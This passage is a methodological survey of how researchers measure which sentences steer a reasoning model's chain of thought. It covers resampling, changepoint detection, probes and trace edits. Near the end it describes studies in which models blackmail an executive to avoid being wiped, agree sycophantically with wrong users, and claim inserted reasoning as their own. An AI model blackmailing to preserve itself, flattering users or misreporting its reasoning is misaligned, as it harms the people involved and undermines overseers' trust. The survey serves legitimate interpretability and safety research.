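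This test can make errors in both directions. "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 25" look almost identical, so the filter may discard a replacement that contains the error of interest. Two wordings of the same plan may have a similarity below 0.8 and count as different. Discarding arithmetic errors would make calculations look less important than they are, which affects any comparison between calculations and plans.

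KL divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made the trace more or less likely to reach the correct answer. A sentence that raises accuracy can have the same score as one that lowers it, and a reader needs the accuracy before and after the sentence to tell them apart.

The same rollouts can measure the effect of a sentence on a later one. For each later sentence Sⱼ in the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues check whether a rollout contains a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. The sentence-to-sentence importance is a difference between two probabilities:

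importance(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ replaced)

The number is positive if Sᵢ makes the later sentence more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In one trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a book numbered 1 to 488. A sentence that planned to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. After finding a difference of 187 − 98 = 89, the model remarked that this seemed large. That remark raised the probability of five later sentences about checking by 0.25 to 0.32. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of one of these checks, a recount of the hundreds place, by 0.22.

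The correct difference is 90, because the units place contains 49 fours and the model had counted 48. The doubt led to a lot of checking, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer. Sentence-to-sentence importance measures which text results from a sentence, whether or not that text is useful.

The definition restricts the second probability to replacements with a different meaning, but the paper's pseudocode uses all replacements. If the published numbers follow the pseudocode, they understate the influence of sentences that the model tends to write again in similar words.

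### Which sentences scored highest

Bogdan and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. They chose ten problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and generated one correct and one wrong trace for each, 20 traces in all. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer. These details and the results below come from the paper before its October 2025 revision, which extended its claims to problem difficulty and question domains.

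GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the sentences into eight categories. Most of the examples here come from a trace about the hexadecimal number 66666.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the question | "I need to find out how many bits" |
| Plan generation | Chooses what to do next | "Let me compute each term" |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula | "Each digit represents a power of 16" |
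| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates symbols | "6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or goes back | "There's a discrepancy here" |
| Result consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | "So, 419,430 in decimal" |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier work | "let me check my calculations again" |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

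Active computation was the largest category, at 32.7% of all sentences. Fact retrieval made up 20.1%, while plans accounted for 15.5% and expressions of uncertainty for 14.0%.

Sentences that generate plans or manage uncertainty had higher average counterfactual importance than sentences that retrieve facts or perform computations. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that sentences organizing the reasoning steer a trace more than sentences doing calculations, and they describe thought anchors as typically planning or backtracking sentences. Among the rarer categories, problem setup scored moderately high, self-checking lower, and final answer emission lowest.

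Forcing the model to answer early gave a different ranking of sentence types. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted each trace after every sentence, forced an answer 100 times, and measured how far the distribution of answers had moved since the previous sentence. Active computation sentences scored highest on this measure.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A model is equally likely to choose either of two methods, one of which leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and the other 20%. Before it chooses, the value of the prefix is 0.55. The sentence in which it chooses the better method raises the value to 0.9, but an answer forced at that point is no better than before, because the model hasn't calculated anything yet. Once it does the calculation, the forced answer becomes much more accurate, but the value stays near 0.9 because the model was already going to do that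 calculation after choosing the method.

Forced answers therefore measure what the model can already work out from the text, while counterfactual importance measures what it will go on to do. A calculation the model needs can still have a low counterfactual score, because if the model writes something else at that point, it may do the same calculation two sentences later.

Several things weaken the ranking of categories. Earlier sentences generally have more opportunity to influence the outcome, and the categories tend to appear at different points in the trace. On average, problem setup comes about a tenth of the way through and final answer emission about nine-tenths. Bogdan and colleagues plot importance against average position, which shows these differences but does not correct for them. Resampling calculations also produced fewer sentences with a different meaning than resampling plans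 did, so the scores for calculations rest on fewer rollouts. The labels are also debatable. In the hexadecimal trace, GPT-4o classed "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although the sentence proposes an explanation rather than a plan.

### Other models and other subjects

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten problems, the same sampling settings and another 20 traces. Planning and uncertainty sentences again scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because DeepSeek trained both models on text written by its larger model R1, and they may have learned the same patterns from it.

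Results from other subjects are mixed. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) examines reasoning from premises that contradict what a model learned in training. With an ordinary prompt, the thought anchors were mainly fact retrieval and uncertainty management. When the prompt told the model to first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, the anchors shifted to plan generation and active computation, and accuracy improved. According to the paper, the model had been recalling real-world facts and struggling to reconcile them with the premises, which would mean that the facts were influential because they distracted the model.

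*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, another LessWrong post, applied the methods of Bogdan and colleagues to legal reasoning and found little overlap between the different measures of importance. It used different models for different techniques, which may partly explain why the results differed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* instead estimates how each part of a trace affects the probability of the text after it. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, it found notable differences in structure between models and subjects. The high scores for plans are best read as a result about hard mathematics problems, where choosing a method is often the difficult part.

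### The number of bits in hexadecimal 66666

The paper's main example is the question of how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Hexadecimal is base 16, and each digit corresponds to four bits. Multiplying five digits by four bits gives 20, which is one too many because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and a number is not normally written with a leading zero.

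The model makes the tempting mistake early, calculating 20 bits in sentence 8 (numbering from 0). It then writes a question about whether the rule always holds in sentence 9 and a reassurance in sentence 10. Sentence 12 raises the possibility of converting the number or checking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 introduces the idea of calculating the value in decimal and then finding how many bits it needs.

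The model follows this plan and finds that the number is 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it needs 19 bits. That conflicts with the model's earlier answer, so it repeats the calculation and gets 19 again. It still goes back and forth for several sentences. After sentence 73, every rollout reaches the correct answer.

According to Bogdan and colleagues, accuracy over 100 rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers don't show this rise, because at sentence 13 the model has only a plan and no new result. Rollouts that continue from sentence 12 do poorly unless the model then takes up a suitable method, though a reader might well choose that sentence as the turning point because it mentions the leading zero that causes the error.

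The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13, along with the outcome of each rollout:

| What the replacement proposed | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Writing the first digit, 6, as 0110 | Wrong |
| Converting the number to decimal first | Correct |
| Converting the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Thinking about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Converting the number step by step | Correct |

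The first replacement shows the leading zero but still leads to a wrong answer, probably because writing each digit as four bits repeats the assumption behind the error, so counting the bits gives 20 again. Converting to decimal avoids that assumption and reveals that the two answers disagree. If so, sentence 13 matters because it introduces an independent check, and a digit-by-digit check would have been much less useful.

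The list also shows how hard it is to filter by meaning. The replacement that proposes converting to decimal first is the original plan in other words. Two of the five alternatives succeed, but excluding this one leaves one success in four and makes the original sentence look more important. Five rollouts are far too few to estimate either rate, but the choice of whether to exclude such replacements also affects the full set of 100.

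This trace is also a counterexample to any strong form of prefix dominance. It opens with a wrong answer and an argument for it, but a single later sentence makes the model likely to reach the correct answer.

### Counterfactual importance and advantage

Advantage is a change in value:

advantage = V(prefix with the step) − V(prefix before the step)

Counterfactual importance instead compares the step with alternatives of different meaning. It is simplest to compare the two in terms of a single chosen answer, with the difference in value in place of KL divergence:

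counterfactual gap = V(prefix with the step) − V(prefix with a different step)

Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.9 with a certain step and 0.4 with the alternatives, and the model writes this step or an equivalent one 60% of the time. The counterfactual gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The value before the step is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the advantage is only 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

In general, if q is the probability that the model writes an equivalent step, and equivalent steps have equal value, then

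advantage = (1 − q) × counterfactual gap

The counterfactual gap measures how much depends on the model taking this step rather than a different one, while the advantage measures how much the model's prospects changed when it took the step. If the model wrote an equivalent step 99% of the time, the gap would still be 0.5, but the advantage would be 0.005. The step would be just as necessary, but an observer would learn almost nothing new from seeing it.

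The gap is therefore more useful for deciding whether to block or replace a step, while the advantage shows where a particular trace's chance of success rose or fell. A routine step such as carrying a 1 can have a large gap but a tiny advantage, so it would be misleading to call it the moment the trace succeeded.

Counterfactual and resampling importance differ in the same way when measured with KL divergence. If there are only two possible answers, the step in the example has a counterfactual importance of 0.75 nats and a resampling importance of 0.15 nats. Resampling importance is more similar to advantage, because both compare the step with everything the model might have written, including the same step again.

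The formula also limits how predictable a step with a large advantage can be. The gap can't exceed the value with the step, so the advantage is at most (1 − q) times that value. The decisive step in Du and colleagues' geometry trace raised the value from about 0.52 to about 0.94, an advantage of 0.42, so 1 − q must be at least 0.42/0.94, or about 0.45. If equivalent steps have equal value, the model would have written a step with a different meaning at least 45% of the time.

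The advantages along a trace also sum to the final outcome (1 for the chosen answer, 0 for any other) minus the value at the start. So a correct trace that starts with a value of 0.5 has advantages that total 0.5, however long it is. The sum of counterfactual gaps has no such limit, and a long calculation can contain dozens of steps that each have a gap of 0.5.

Most sentences in a long trace must have small advantages, because the squared advantages sum to p(1 − p) when averaged over many traces for one question. Here p is the probability of the chosen answer at the start. With p = 0.5 and 144 sentences, the average squared advantage is 0.25/144, which corresponds to a typical change of about 4 percentage points per sentence. A single change of 40 points contributes 0.16, nearly two-thirds of the average sum of squares for a whole trace.

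Estimating advantage uses every rollout, whereas estimating the gap uses only those in which the replacement differs in meaning. If the model writes an equivalent step 60% of the time, 40 of 100 rollouts remain, and if it does so 95% of the time, five remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten remain, so the estimate is least reliable for the steps the model is most likely to take.

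## How many samples are needed, and cheaper estimates

Resampling a whole trace takes many tokens because every sentence needs its own set of rollouts. The traces of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts of about 2,100 tokens at each sentence come to about 30 million tokens per trace, or 600 million for all 20 traces. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of sentences and the average length of a rollout. Drawing fewer rollouts saves tokens but makes the estimates noisier.

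### Sampling error

Estimating a prefix's value V from n rollouts gives a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/n). At V = 0.5, where the error is largest, 100 rollouts give a standard error of 0.05. The effect of a sentence is the difference between two independent estimates, so its standard error is about 0.07. An apparent rise from 0.50 to 0.57 is therefore no larger than the usual difference between two sets of rollouts from the same prefix.

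Du and colleagues calculate how large a change must be for a test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time. With 50 rollouts per prefix, the change must be about 0.28. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 392 rollouts per prefix. The table applies their formula to other sample sizes, assuming values near 0.5 and a trace of 144 sentences.

| Rollouts per sentence | Standard error of a value | Standard error of a change | Smallest change detected 80% of the time | Tokens per trace (millions) |
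|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 30 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 121 |

Most real changes are much smaller than these. In a trace of 144 sentences that starts at a value of 0.5, the typical change per sentence is about 0.04, so with 100 rollouts most of the measured change between sentences is noise.

Testing many sentences adds false findings. If no sentence in the trace had any effect, 144 tests at the 5% level would still flag about seven. Du and colleagues found that only 1.8% of steps changed the value by a clear margin in one of their models. At that rate, a trace of 144 steps would contain two or three such steps, fewer than the number of false findings.

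Errors also come in pairs, because neighbouring sentences share a set of rollouts. If that set happens to contain too many correct answers, the first sentence seems to help and the second seems to hurt. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for a real gain that the second sentence undid.

### Fewer rollouts after filtering by meaning

Counterfactual importance excludes the rollouts in which the model wrote a sentence similar to the original. If 50 of 100 rollouts remain, the standard error of that side of the comparison rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and if only ten remain, it rises to 0.16.

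Noise also biases KL divergence upwards, because it can't be negative. For two sets of n₁ and n₂ rollouts drawn from the same distribution over K answers, its expected value is roughly ½(K − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With five possible answers, that is 0.04 nats for two sets of 100 rollouts, but 0.22 nats if filtering leaves only ten in one set. A sentence can therefore score higher simply because the model rarely writes anything else in its place. The filter removes more rollouts for calculations than for plans, so this bias should raise scores more for calculations. Bogdan and colleagues still found higher scores for plans, which this bias can't explain.

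Because the filter uses only the replacement sentence, an experimenter can get more usable rollouts from the same number of tokens by generating many single sentences, discarding those that repeat the original, and continuing only the rest to a final answer. Suppose the model repeats the original sentence 95% of the time and the experimenter wants 50 replacements that differ from it. Completing 1,000 rollouts would take about 2.1 million tokens, while generating 1,000 sentences of 29 tokens and completing only 50 of them would take about 134,000.

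### Changepoint detection

If the value stays nearly constant over many sentences, the rollouts from all of those sentences estimate the same number and can be combined. Changepoint detection looks for the places where a series moves from one level to another. Du and colleagues use it in four steps:

1. Estimate the value after every step of the trace, with 50 rollouts each.
2. Divide the trace into segments, each with a single constant value. More segments always fit the counts better, so the method charges a fixed penalty for each boundary and keeps a boundary only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.
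3. Pool the rollouts on each side of a boundary, and keep the boundary only if the jump is larger than 0.1 with at least 95% probability.
4. Discard the boundary if the data don't single out one step as its position.

They simulated flat traces and chose the smallest penalty that led to a false boundary in at most 2% of them. For most of their data, this penalty was 6 in units of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted values give to the observed counts.

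Suppose the rollouts are correct 50% of the time over ten steps and 70% of the time over the next ten, with 500 rollouts on each side. Fitting 0.5 and 0.7 separately improves the log-likelihood by 21 over fitting 0.6 throughout, so the method keeps the boundary. If the second level is 60%, the improvement is only about 5 and the method misses the jump. With 25 steps on each side of this smaller jump, the improvement is about 13, which exceeds the penalty. The method still discards the boundary, because a jump estimated at 0.1 is about as likely to be smaller than 0.1 as larger.

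Du and colleagues compared changepoint detection with testing each step separately for a change larger than 0.1. In simulated traces with one jump of 0.2, changepoint detection identified the exact step 73% to 77% of the time, compared with 38% to 42% for separate tests. Separate tests also flagged at least one step in 14% to 25% of flat traces, while changepoint detection did so in less than 0.04%. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard way to limit the share of false findings, removed nearly all the false alarms from the separate tests, but they then found the jump less than 5% of the time.

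Real traces have no known correct answer to check the selected steps against, so Du and colleagues split the rollouts at random into two halves and checked whether findings from one half held up in the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected by changepoint detection held up, compared with 10% to 36% of those selected by separate tests.

The method assumes that the value moves in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a gradual rise over five steps, the method attributed the whole rise to a single step 81% of the time. They estimate that 4% to 13% of their real traces contain a gradual change, and the estimate is highest for the model in thinking mode. The method also can't detect a change that lasts for only one step, because each segment must contain at least two steps.

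### Forking Fast

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how closely estimates from a few rollouts match estimates from many. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence. They generated 200 rollouts for each likely next token at each position, for a total of 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

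The noise fell almost exactly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. With hundreds of rollouts, the jagged curves became smooth except at a few sharp changes. Much of the small-scale movement in curves based on few completions is sampling noise, including in the 2024 study of forking tokens, which described the model's changes of answer as chaotic.

Their estimator also begins with changepoint detection, but it allows the outcome distribution to drift slowly within a segment:

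1. Divide the trace into segments at the sharp changes.
2. At each position, average the answer counts with those of its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. The average never crosses a boundary between segments.
3. Set the penalty and the width of the averaging window by cross-validation, which means fitting the curve to most of the rollouts and checking how well it predicts the rest.

The boundaries are essential because averaging across a sharp change spreads it over the surrounding text. In one example from the reasoning model, the error, measured in total variation distance, was 0.27 when averaging without boundaries and 0.009 with the full method.

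For the reasoning model, smoothing made five rollouts per sentence as accurate as about 25 without smoothing, and 30 as accurate as about 93. At 100 rollouts the gain was only about 10%. Smoothing helped more when Llama was resampled at every token, because neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same outcome distribution. The gain there reached a factor of 22 at five rollouts.

These averages mostly reflect the flat stretches, where smoothing helps most. Smoothing still helped near changes of at least 0.10 in total variation distance, but it gave no advantage near changes of at least 0.15 and was slightly worse than the raw counts near changes of at least 0.20. It is therefore least useful at the sentences an experimenter most wants to measure.

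Its uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. On the questions used for development, intervals that should have covered 90% of the observed data covered only 48% to 64%. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals. Anyone who needs a margin of error for a particular sentence therefore still has to sample more rollouts from that point.

Sampling at fewer positions also saves tokens, but it makes sharp changes harder to locate. For Llama with 30 rollouts per position, the error near forking points rose from 0.07 when the researchers sampled every fourth token to 0.16 when they sampled every sixteenth. Wider spacing barely increased the error further, because the method had already effectively missed the fork.

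### Searching by halves

An experimenter can also use early results to choose where to sample next. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) describes one such method, Pivotal Token Search. It estimates the chance of success at both ends of a passage. If the difference is large, it splits the passage in two and repeats the process on each part until the difference across a part is small or only one token is left.

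Applied to the sentences of a 144-sentence trace, this search would find a single jump with about ten sets of rollouts instead of 145. At 400 rollouts per set, it would use about 8 million tokens, compared with 121 million for sampling at every sentence.

The search can miss a fall in the chance of success followed by a rise, because a passage that contains both may start and end at similar values. The report's guarantee that the search finds every pivotal token holds only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction. The trace about hexadecimal 66666 doesn't meet this condition, since its accuracy fell before it jumped.

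### Probes that predict importance

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To train a probe to predict sentence importance, a researcher first labels the sentences in a set of traces by resampling, then runs the model over each trace once and records its activations at every sentence. The trained probe can estimate importance in a new trace from one pass over about 4,200 tokens, instead of 30 million tokens of rollouts.

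*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) reports that such probes identify important sentences reliably, and takes this as evidence that importance scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement. That is partly right, because a probe can't predict pure sampling noise on new data. But a probe could succeed by detecting plans, early sentences, or any other feature that correlates with high scores, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information or that the score measures a causal effect.

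Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues tested some of these alternatives in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026). They call a step important if removing it stops the model from reaching the correct answer, which differs from importance under resampling. Their probes were right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model processed each step without the preceding text, and simple features such as length and position were much worse at predicting the labels. However, a probe on a model with random, untrained weights also did better than chance, so some of the accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. Standard tools for interpreting the probe's weights gave no clear result.

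A probe with 80% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the steps it flags when important steps are rare. Nikankin and colleagues used equal numbers of important and removable steps, and left out steps their procedure could not clearly classify. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time about both kinds of step, but only 18 of every 1,000 steps are important, the share Du and colleagues found under their own definition. For every 1,000 steps, the probe will flag about 14 important ones and 196 others, so only about 7% of the flagged steps will be important.

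### Sycophantic anchors

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) looked for the sentences where this happens. They wrote conversations in which a user describes a personal worry, asks a multiple-choice science question and suggests a wrong answer. They kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure. In one example, the user's grandmother comes from a village that a tsunami destroyed, and the user suggests an answer about tidal waves. The model favours the correct answer until its fifth sentence, where it mentions the village and switches to the user's answer.

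The sycophantic-anchor study used 20 rollouts at every sentence of 509 traces, each about 20 sentences long, or over 200,000 rollouts in total. A sycophantic anchor is a sentence that lowers the share of correct rollouts by at least 50 percentage points, and a correct-reasoning anchor is one that raises it by at least 50 points. These changes are advantages rather than counterfactual gaps.

The high threshold protects against noise. If the true value is 0.5 on both sides of a sentence, two sets of 20 rollouts will differ by 50 points or more only about 0.2% of the time, but by 10 points or more about 64% of the time. Duszenko and colleagues' results for a 10-point threshold therefore probably include many false anchors.

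In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of sycophantic traces contained an anchor, compared with 13% of correct ones. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends on a few pivotal sentences, whereas correct reasoning is spread more evenly. But the model's initial chance of answering correctly could alone produce this difference. If that chance is 80%, it rises by a net 20 percentage points in a trace that ends correctly and falls by 80 in one that ends in the wrong answer.

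The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with their definition. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in this model. If these all came from the roughly 141 traces that contained an anchor, they averaged about ten per trace. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice before it has to recover, so ten anchors would require accuracy to rise and fall through most of the trace.

Across four models, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct-reasoning anchors with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two groups, so guessing scores 50%. This task assumes someone has already found the anchors. A monitor would need to tell sycophantic anchors from ordinary sentences, which was somewhat harder, with a balanced accuracy of 73% to 78%.

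The researchers report splitting the data randomly into training and test sets. If sentences from one conversation appeared in both sets, a probe could score well by recognizing the conversation. When Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe to classify sentences by category, they avoided this by keeping all the sentences from a problem in the same set.

The probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 15.2% for Llama, but trailed it by 8.7% for Falcon-H1R-7B. In Falcon at least, the words alone carried as much usable information as the probe could get from the activations.

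A second set of probes explained up to 74% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's. That preference was measured by forcing an answer rather than by running rollouts. Forcing an answer takes only a few extra tokens per sentence, so using a probe instead saves little computation.

### An order of work for a limited budget

For one trace of 144 sentences, the following plan takes about 11 million tokens, roughly a third of the cost of 100 rollouts at every sentence:

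1. Draw 100 full responses to the question, which takes about 0.4 million tokens. If nearly all of them give the same answer, choose another question unless the trace being studied is one of the exceptions.
2. Draw 20 rollouts at every sentence, for about 6 million tokens, and run changepoint detection. With a penalty of 6, dividing the trace into segments finds a jump of 0.2 about three-quarters of the time if the value is flat for ten sentences on each side.
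3. Add candidates from cheaper methods. Scalena and colleagues use the model's answer probabilities after each step, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a number of passes through the model that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Neither should rule a sentence out, since forced answers can miss an important plan and the attribution method measures effects on the probability of later text.
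4. Choose about five candidates and draw 200 new rollouts on each side of each one, for about 4 million tokens. This detects a change of 0.14 about 80% of the time. Leave the original rollouts out of the final estimate, because a sentence chosen for its large apparent effect will usually have been helped by luck. In Du and colleagues' data, effects selected by separate tests shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size in the other half of the rollouts.
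5. If the question is whether the trace needed a particular sentence, generate replacement sentences first and complete only those with a different meaning.

A probe becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of traces to search. Its training and test sets should contain different questions, and it should be compared with a classifier that uses only each sentence's text and position. The sentences the probe ranks highest should then be checked with new rollouts.

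## Editing or removing a step

Resampling replaces a sentence with another that the model generates, so it is hard to test a particular alternative, such as a doubt or a wrong number, if the model rarely writes one at that point. Many experimenters write the alternative themselves or delete the sentence. This takes little compute, but the model's reaction to the edit can hide the original sentence's effect.

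### How a model can undo an edit

Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 by writing "7 + 8 = 15. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8." If an experimenter deletes "carry 1" and keeps the rest, the model will probably still answer 85, because the next sentence already adds the carried 1. Nikankin and colleagues measure a step's importance by removing it, partly because removal is easy to apply to many steps at once and could help shorten traces. Removal suits that purpose, but a step that can be removed from a finished trace without changing the answer may still be the reason the model wrote the later steps.

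Cutting the trace at the edit and letting the model continue avoids this problem, but the model can still restore what the experimenter took out, for example by mentioning the carry a sentence later. If the experimenter changes the step to "7 + 8 = 14", the model may correct it, or ignore it and continue with 15. The answer is still 85 each time, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the original sentence didn't matter.

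A correct answer doesn't show whether the model corrected an error in its trace or ignored the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly even after an error is injected into the trace. To find out why, it varies the text around the error. It ends the trace right after the error so that the model can't correct it in writing, and it uses an instruction to rely on the trace to test whether the model had been ignoring it.

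The model may also react to the edit as foreign text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open models and altered half of the traces. Without a warning that someone might have changed the trace, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, they did only modestly better, and often not significantly so, even when half the trace was missing. When told that one step had changed, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time.

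A model can resist an edit without reporting it, so the lack of a report doesn't rule out resistance. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for simple preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and then inserted reasoning that favoured the opposite choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference 48.6% of the time. In about a quarter of all cases, it did so and then, when asked, said the inserted text was its own. The text was in a marked block of the visible response, so the result may not apply to the model's real reasoning trace.

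Text edits may also exaggerate how much a model relies on a step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) concludes that they do, based on a comparison with patching, which changes the network's internal representation of the step. On questions that link several facts, 111 answers changed only under the text edit and 14 only under the patch, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. But the patch was at layer 8, and information about the original fact could already have reached later tokens in earlier layers, so the patch may instead understate the model's reliance on the step.

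### On-policy and off-policy edits

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., ICLR 2026) compares the two kinds of edit.

In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. by an executive named Kyle, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing. In both, the researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, considering consequences, suggesting an alternative, pausing, or questioning the approach.

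The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models' traces and from the same model's traces in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, they cut the trace, sampled many possible next sentences, and kept those close in meaning to the target. They inserted sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace. Inserting them at random positions gave a similar pattern.

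The effects of all three kinds of off-policy text clustered near zero. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion, and did the same for mathematics problems. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ignored the sentence and the percentage in which it changed its plan.

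| Inserted text | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| On-policy | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

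In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as on-policy ones but barely changed the final decision. So the model's tendency to ignore foreign text can explain only part of the difference. The new plan may also be worse. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to consider using Kyle's affair against him. The table also has no row for traces without an insertion, and a model may often change direction within two sentences anyway.

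In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The advantage of on-policy text may therefore be specific to decisions like these.

It is also unclear why on-policy sentences work better. Identical words have the same effect whoever wrote them, so the difference must come from what the sentences say and how they fit the context. A sentence sampled from the model may say more than intended. The paper's examples of a pause include "Think carefully before continuing" and "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", and the second already proposes a peaceful plan. If on-policy sentences contain such proposals more often, they will reduce blackmail more because of the proposals, not the pause.

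### Resilience and content that stays away

Counterfactual importance requires only that the replacement sentence differ from the original. If the model restores the content three sentences later, the measure can miss what would have happened without it. Macar and colleagues therefore define resilience, the number of times they must resample a sentence before its content stops returning:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and generate the rest again.
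2. Find the new sentence most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score, cut just before the matching sentence, and generate again.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the target is "Must prevent wipe at all costs" in sentence 10. If the first new continuation repeats the idea in sentence 25, the experimenter cuts there and generates again. If the idea doesn't return, the sentence has a resilience of 1.

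The score also depends on how much text follows. If each later sentence has a 2% chance of passing the threshold by accident, the chance that at least one passes is 64% with 50 later sentences and 18% with ten. Early sentences can therefore look more resilient than late ones. Content that the prompt repeats, such as Kyle's role, will also tend to return because the model can still read it there.

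Macar and colleagues then define a stricter importance measure, counterfactual++ importance, which requires the content to be absent from the whole continuation:

importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( P(answer | no sentence from i onwards resembles Sᵢ) ‖ P(answer | Sᵢ) )

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to four reasoning models, using 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in every model and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair, were harder to remove and had higher importance++. They conclude that self-preservation statements look more like after-the-fact justifications than causes of the decision.

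With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 nats corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sampling noise alone would normally produce a larger divergence, since two sets of 100 rollouts from the same evenly split distribution differ by about 0.01 nats on average. The figures could be this low because nearly every rollout from these positions ended the same way, in which case no sentence there could have changed the outcome much.

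A separate test also suggests that these statements matter little. When Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed, whether the inserted text was on-policy or off-policy. But the model could still read about the wipe in the prompt, so neither test removed the threat. The researchers call this a null result and don't treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

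### The bias from selecting on later text

Keeping only the rollouts in which the removed content never returns means selecting them by something that happens after the edit. This can make a sentence look important when it has no effect.

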